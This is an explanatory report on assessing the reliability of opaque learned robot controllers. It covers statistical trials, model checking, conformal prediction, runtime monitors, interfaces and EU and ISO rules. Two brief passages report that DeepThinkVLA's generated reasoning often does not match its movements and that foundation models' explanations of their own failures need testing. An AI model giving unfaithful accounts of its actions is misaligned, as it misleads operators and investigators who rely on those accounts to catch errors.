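VLAs are a type of robotic foundation model. These models learn from large and varied datasets and can adapt to many tasks or robots with little extra engineering. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 of them against 149 criteria for industrial use, such as safety, response time and the cost of integration. They made the 48,276 judgements with the help of a language model and checked them against expert opinion.

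Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in a few areas and poorly in the rest. The survey covers published work, so a company may have a better system than the ones in its papers. But a strong benchmark score doesn't show that a model is ready to run a cobot beside people.

Kube and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a foundation model works as one general mechanism or as a collection of specialists for different situations. If it is a collection, good performance on housing A may be a poor guide to what it will do with housing C, even if the two look alike to a person. They also note that some foundation models can generate explanations or account for their own failures. DeepThinkVLA's results are a good reason to test such accounts before operators rely on them.

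### The practical risks of opacity

The most direct risk is that errors go unnoticed. Suppose a cobot has learned to recognise housing A by a blue label that happened to appear on most examples of it. It works well until a supplier puts the same label on housing B. An engineer reviewing a readable rule such as "blue label means A" would have noticed the problem. With an unreadable network, the engineer may not notice it until a batch of products has been assembled wrongly. A plausible but unfaithful explanation on the screen, such as "the outline matches A", could delay the discovery further by sending the engineer to check the camera.

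A second risk is that managers blame operators for errors they could not have seen. If the display shows a safe path, the operator presses "proceed" and the arm hits a fixture, the log records that a person approved the motion, and someone reading it later may conclude that the operator was careless. To judge this fairly, an investigator needs to know what was on the screen at the time, how old the data were, what chance of success the interface displayed, and how long the operator had to decide. Logging these details with the approval would take little effort and would help distinguish an operator who ignored a warning from one who never received any.

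Like the paper-mill operators in Lee and See's review, people may also refuse to use a system that works well, perhaps because they can't tell why it acts as it does. If workers stop using a cobot and go back to lifting heavy parts by hand, more of them could be injured. An accurate display might prevent this, but a false one could make it worse, because operators who notice an error on the screen may stop believing what it shows even when it is right.

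An opaque controller can be safer than a readable one. Suppose a readable program makes 50 bad plans in every 1,000 and the operator catches 60% of them, so 20 go ahead. An opaque learned controller makes only 10 bad plans in every 1,000, but the operator can't recognise any of them in advance, so all 10 go ahead. If the failures are equally serious, the learned controller is safer.

The comparison depends on the learned controller performing as well in the factory as it did in testing. If a new supplier's parts raise its bad plans to 60 in 1,000, the robot carries out all 60. The readable program may also get worse, to perhaps 80 bad plans in 1,000, but an operator who still catches 60% of them lets only 32 through. A factory that chooses the opaque controller therefore needs a way to detect changed conditions that doesn't rely on the operator spotting bad plans.

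## What evidence beyond the display can justify confidence?

A digital-twin interface shows the robot arm's plan for one situation. Confidence in the program behind it has to cover every situation the robot will meet, including those when nobody is watching the screen. An operator who has approved a hundred good plans has some evidence about the program, but only from those hundred situations and only about faults that were visible on the display.

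Engineers can get firmer evidence from repeated trials, probabilistic model checking and conformal prediction. They can also add a runtime monitor, which checks the robot's behavior as it works and keeps it within safety limits whatever commands its program issues.

### Repeated trials

Suppose the housing cobot makes 299 grasps without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 0.0495, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller. The team can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. 298 grasps would not be quite enough, because the chance would be 0.05004, slightly above the 0.05 cutoff.

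The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, a team that follows this procedure has less than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming that the rate is below 1%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular robot's failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the team knew before testing.

A small number of successful trials can't rule out a substantial failure rate. Parekh and colleagues' meat-cutting robot stopped in all 20 tests with artificial bones, but at 95% confidence it could still miss up to 14% of bones. Huang and colleagues' arm put the cup on the table in 48 of 50 trials, so at the same confidence level its failure rate could be as high as about 12%.

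Showing that failures are very rare takes far more trials. At ten seconds each, 299 grasps take 50 minutes. Claiming a failure rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean grasps, or more than eight hours. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean grasps, or nearly a year of running day and night. Trials can therefore support a claim about how often an arm fumbles parts, but they are impractical for showing that it will almost never hit somebody.

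The team also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every failure. If it allows for one failure, it needs 473 trials to make the same claim. It can't restart the count after a failure unless it changes the robot, because even a robot that fails 1% of the time will eventually make 299 successful grasps in a row, after about 1,900 attempts on average.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as the real work. Grasping one part 299 times from the same spot under the same lamp is closer to a single trial than to 299. The team should take parts from ordinary deliveries, over several shifts. Even then, some changes break the inference:

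- A new part was never in the trials. Suppose the cobot fails on 0.5% of the old housings but on 40% of a new housing C. If C makes up a tenth of deliveries, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.5%.
- New lighting changes the images the program receives. A shadow that never fell on the feeder during testing can make B look like A, and no number of grasps under the old lamps rules this out.
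- A retrained model is a different program. It may be better on average and still fail on parts that the old one handled, so the old trials don't count towards its record.

The team can keep the old camera images and run the retrained model on them, which is an easy way to test whether it still recognises the housings. This check doesn't test the grip, because a recorded image can't show what happens when the new program moves the arm differently.

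### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an outcome instead of estimating it from trials. An engineer describes the robot and its surroundings as a set of states and assigns a probability to each step between states. If those probabilities depend only on the current state, the model is a discrete-time Markov chain. Software such as PRISM then computes the chance of ever reaching a particular state. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) gives two typical queries. One computes the probability of eventually reaching "success", and the other checks whether that probability is at least 0.9. Because the calculation covers every path through the model, it can find a one-in-a-million danger without the many trials needed to observe it.

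*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. The light harms people's eyes, and the worrying case is somebody approaching from the side while the robot changes rows. The model defines a red zone within 3 metres of the robot, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 metres and a green zone beyond. If the detector registers a person in the green or yellow zone, the robot pauses. If a person enters the red zone while the robot is changing rows, the model counts it as an injury.

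The team varied the detector's quality and the person's awareness of risk. A good detector notices people 99% of the time in both outer zones, green and yellow, while an ordinary one notices them 40% of the time in green and 70% in yellow. A person who is aware of the risk enters the green, yellow and red zones with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. For a less aware person, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The software ran 229 instances of PRISM to analyse the model.

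A rough calculation, much simpler than theirs, shows how these numbers combine if a person makes one approach and the detector has one independent chance to detect the person in each outer zone.

| Detector and person | Person walks into the red zone | Detector misses twice | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector, less aware person | 0.245 | 0.18 | 4.4% |
| Ordinary detector, aware person | 0.075 | 0.18 | 1.4% |
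| Good detector, less aware person | 0.245 | 0.0001 | 0.002% |

On these figures, warning people cuts the risk to about a third, while the good detector cuts it to about one in 41,000. Adam and colleagues want engineers to make this kind of comparison before they build anything. But the last row depends heavily on the two misses being independent, and darkness or a dark coat could cause both, just as glare could spoil both images of a housing. If the good detector misses a second time everyone it misses once, the risk is about one in 400, a hundred times higher.

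The guarantee is therefore exact for the model, but it applies to the robot only as far as the model represents the robot accurately. Adam and colleagues' detector accuracies are design scenarios, so engineers would need to run trials to show that a real detector reaches 99%. With a learned policy, engineers also have to estimate the probabilities of its movements from recorded runs, and the estimates go out of date when the part, the lighting or the model changes.

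Some model checkers return a formula instead of a single number. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), the formula gives the chance of reaching a safety-critical state in terms of a few key probabilities. For the strawberry robot in the rough calculation, the formula would be the chance of walking in × (1 − accuracy in green) × (1 − accuracy in yellow). When fog lowers the detector's accuracy, software can recalculate the result almost instantly, which makes the formula a good source for a live display.

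Engineers also use the method to choose what the robot does. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review, describes a shift from checking finished controllers towards generating them from a formal statement of the desired behaviour. A controller generated this way comes with a probability of meeting that statement, though again only within the model.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a program's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction. Suppose the cobot's camera has estimated the positions of 99 parts, and somebody has measured how far each estimate was from the truth. To get 90% coverage:

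1. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
2. Take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 6 millimetres.
3. Draw a circle with a 6-millimetre radius around the next estimate.

The circle will contain the true position at least 90% of the time if the next part comes from the same source as the other 99. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places fall within the circle. This holds regardless of the shape of the errors or how the program works, so it applies to an unreadable neural network as well as to a formula.

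The same method can produce a set of possible identities. Here the error is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct housing. If the 90th of the 99 errors is 0.75, the set includes every housing with a probability of at least 0.25. After one image, A has a probability of 0.7 and B has 0.3, so the set contains both. After the second image, B's probability of about 0.10 is below 0.25, so the set contains only A. An operator may find "A or B" easier to act on than a percentage.

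The coverage rate is an average, however, and operators could easily overestimate what it guarantees. Suppose that out of 1,000 parts the program names a single housing for 900 and both housings for 100. The sets with both always include the right one, so all 100 errors that 90% coverage allows could be among the 900 single answers, making about 11% of them wrong. A rare housing that makes up 5% of deliveries could be missing from its set every time without breaking the guarantee. Engineers can compute separate margins for each housing, but then they need enough past examples of each.

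The guarantee also assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. A new part or lamp invalidates this assumption, just as it invalidates the trial calculation. After retraining, the team has to measure the new model's errors and recompute the margin.

### Runtime monitors and independent limits

A runtime monitor checks a few measurements while the robot works, and slows or stops the robot when they cross a limit. It doesn't need to predict how often the program will go wrong.

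*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that visits four waypoints and samples radiation. One module handles the route, the battery and the sampling. A separate "safety wrapper" has three modes and limits the robot's speed and operation according to the radiation it senses. These limits apply even if the first module chooses a poor route, whatever the reason. Since the wrapper is part of a PRISM model, the example shows how to divide the work but provides no evidence of how reliably a physical wrapper would react.

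For a cobot, the equivalent is often speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a minimum distance between the moving arm and any person. Suppose somebody walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 64 centimetres and the arm about 13. With 10 centimetres added for sensor error, the system has to start reacting when the person is 87 centimetres away.

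If the sensor detects the person, the brakes work as measured, and the person walks no faster than expected, the arm will stop before the person reaches it. This is true even if the program has misidentified the housing the arm is holding. The monitor should have its own sensor, because a smear on a shared camera could prevent both the planner and the monitor from detecting a person.

The evidence for an independent monitor also stays valid for longer. Retraining the policy invalidates the evidence from the 299 recorded grasps, but the stopping-distance tests remain valid as long as the arm's load, top speed and brakes are the same. The monitor has a much narrower job, though, and won't stop the cobot from putting housing B in the fixture for A unless someone is standing too close.

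### How an interface could present the evidence

Most of this evidence is in engineers' files, where it can't help the person deciding whether to press "proceed". The interface could put a short summary next to the planned action: "Housings A and B. Lamp setting 2. Program version 14. 299 test grasps, no failures." The number of trials matters as much as the result, since "100% successful" could describe 299 grasps or three.

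The interface should also warn the operator when the current scene lies outside the tested conditions. Some checks are easy and nearly exact, such as reading the software's version number or identifying the delivery by its barcode. If version 15 is running but the tests covered version 14, the screen should show the mismatch until somebody has repeated the tests on version 15.

Unfamiliar images are harder to detect reliably. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 images are outside the tested range, and a detector catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. That makes 49 false alarms, so only 18 of 67 warnings are justified, and operators will soon learn to dismiss them. It would help if each warning included what had changed ("brighter than any test image"), so that the operator could check it at a glance.

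A record of past predictions helps the operator judge the next one. For example, the screen could show that of the last 50 grasps given about a 75% chance of success, 31 succeeded. If the predictions were accurate, around 37 or 38 should have succeeded, and a result this low would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so a maintenance engineer should look for a cause.

Operators' decisions can distort this record. If operators stop the grasps that look worst, the rest may succeed 90% of the time even though the program gave every grasp a 75% chance of success. The program would then seem too cautious, when in fact the operators were catching its mistakes. The log should therefore include the stopped plans, and engineers could run a sample of them later in a test cell.

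DNV, a company that assesses and certifies industrial equipment, proposes a broader version of this idea in a position paper on "probabilistic digital twins". It argues that digital twins usually leave out the uncertainties that matter for risk, while risk models often rely on long-run averages and historical data. A probabilistic layer on top of the twin would update the risk estimate as conditions change. DNV says detailed simulations may be too slow for this because including uncertainty multiplies the computation. It suggests fast approximations instead, which would also need testing.

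### What standards and law require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and its current edition dates from February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the task program (ISO, 2025). Both parts now include material from an earlier specification on collaborative robots, but neither uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. For example, a robot that is safe when handling a foam block may be dangerous when handling a knife.

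The standard has separate clauses for safety functions, such as speed and separation monitoring and force limits, and for information for use, such as warnings and the instruction handbook. ISO standards are voluntary, although laws and contracts can give them more weight.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some of its requirements concern what operators know, while others must be met regardless of what the operator does.

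| Requirement | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Where relevant, machinery with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy must communicate its planned actions comprehensibly | Information for operators |
| Control information must be clear and must not overload the operator | Information for operators |
| Instructions must describe the remaining risks | Information for operators |
| Faults and logic errors in the control system must not create hazards | Safety independent of the operator |
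| Foreseeable human errors must not create hazards | Safety independent of the operator |
| Self-evolving machinery must stay within its defined task and movement space | Safety independent of the operator |

The first requirement is close to a requirement for a plan display, since its examples of what the machine should communicate are "what it is going to do and why". The "why" could be difficult for a learned policy to provide, because the reasoning DeepThinkVLA generates often doesn't match its movements. The requirement appears under ergonomics, next to one under which manufacturers must avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. That second requirement counts against a design in which somebody has to approve every plan for eight hours.

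The regulation also requires manufacturers to first remove hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures for the risks that remain, and only then inform users about the residual risks. A manufacturer can't leave out a practicable safeguard because a virtual robot arm shown in a headset will warn people. Even emergency stops must supplement other safeguards rather than replace them.

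Retraining can also have legal consequences. A digital change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain additional protection. For self-evolving machinery, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to show them to operators.

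The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds more specific duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions that give the accuracy found in testing and the known circumstances that could affect it. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which is close to a legal duty to support calibrated trust. Article 15 requires the system itself to be accurate and robust, a requirement that doesn't depend on the operator.

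These articles no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Unless the Commission sets an earlier date, cobot makers will be under the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before the AI-specific requirements take effect.

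Not every AI program in a cobot will have to meet those requirements. The Omnibus narrows the meaning of "safety component" to a part that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to its introduction, software meant solely for user assistance has no safety function. A display that helps an operator spot the wrong housing would probably fall outside the definition. But if the factory relied on the same display to keep people out of the arm's path, a frozen screen could endanger someone, and the maker would find it much harder to argue that the display only assists users.
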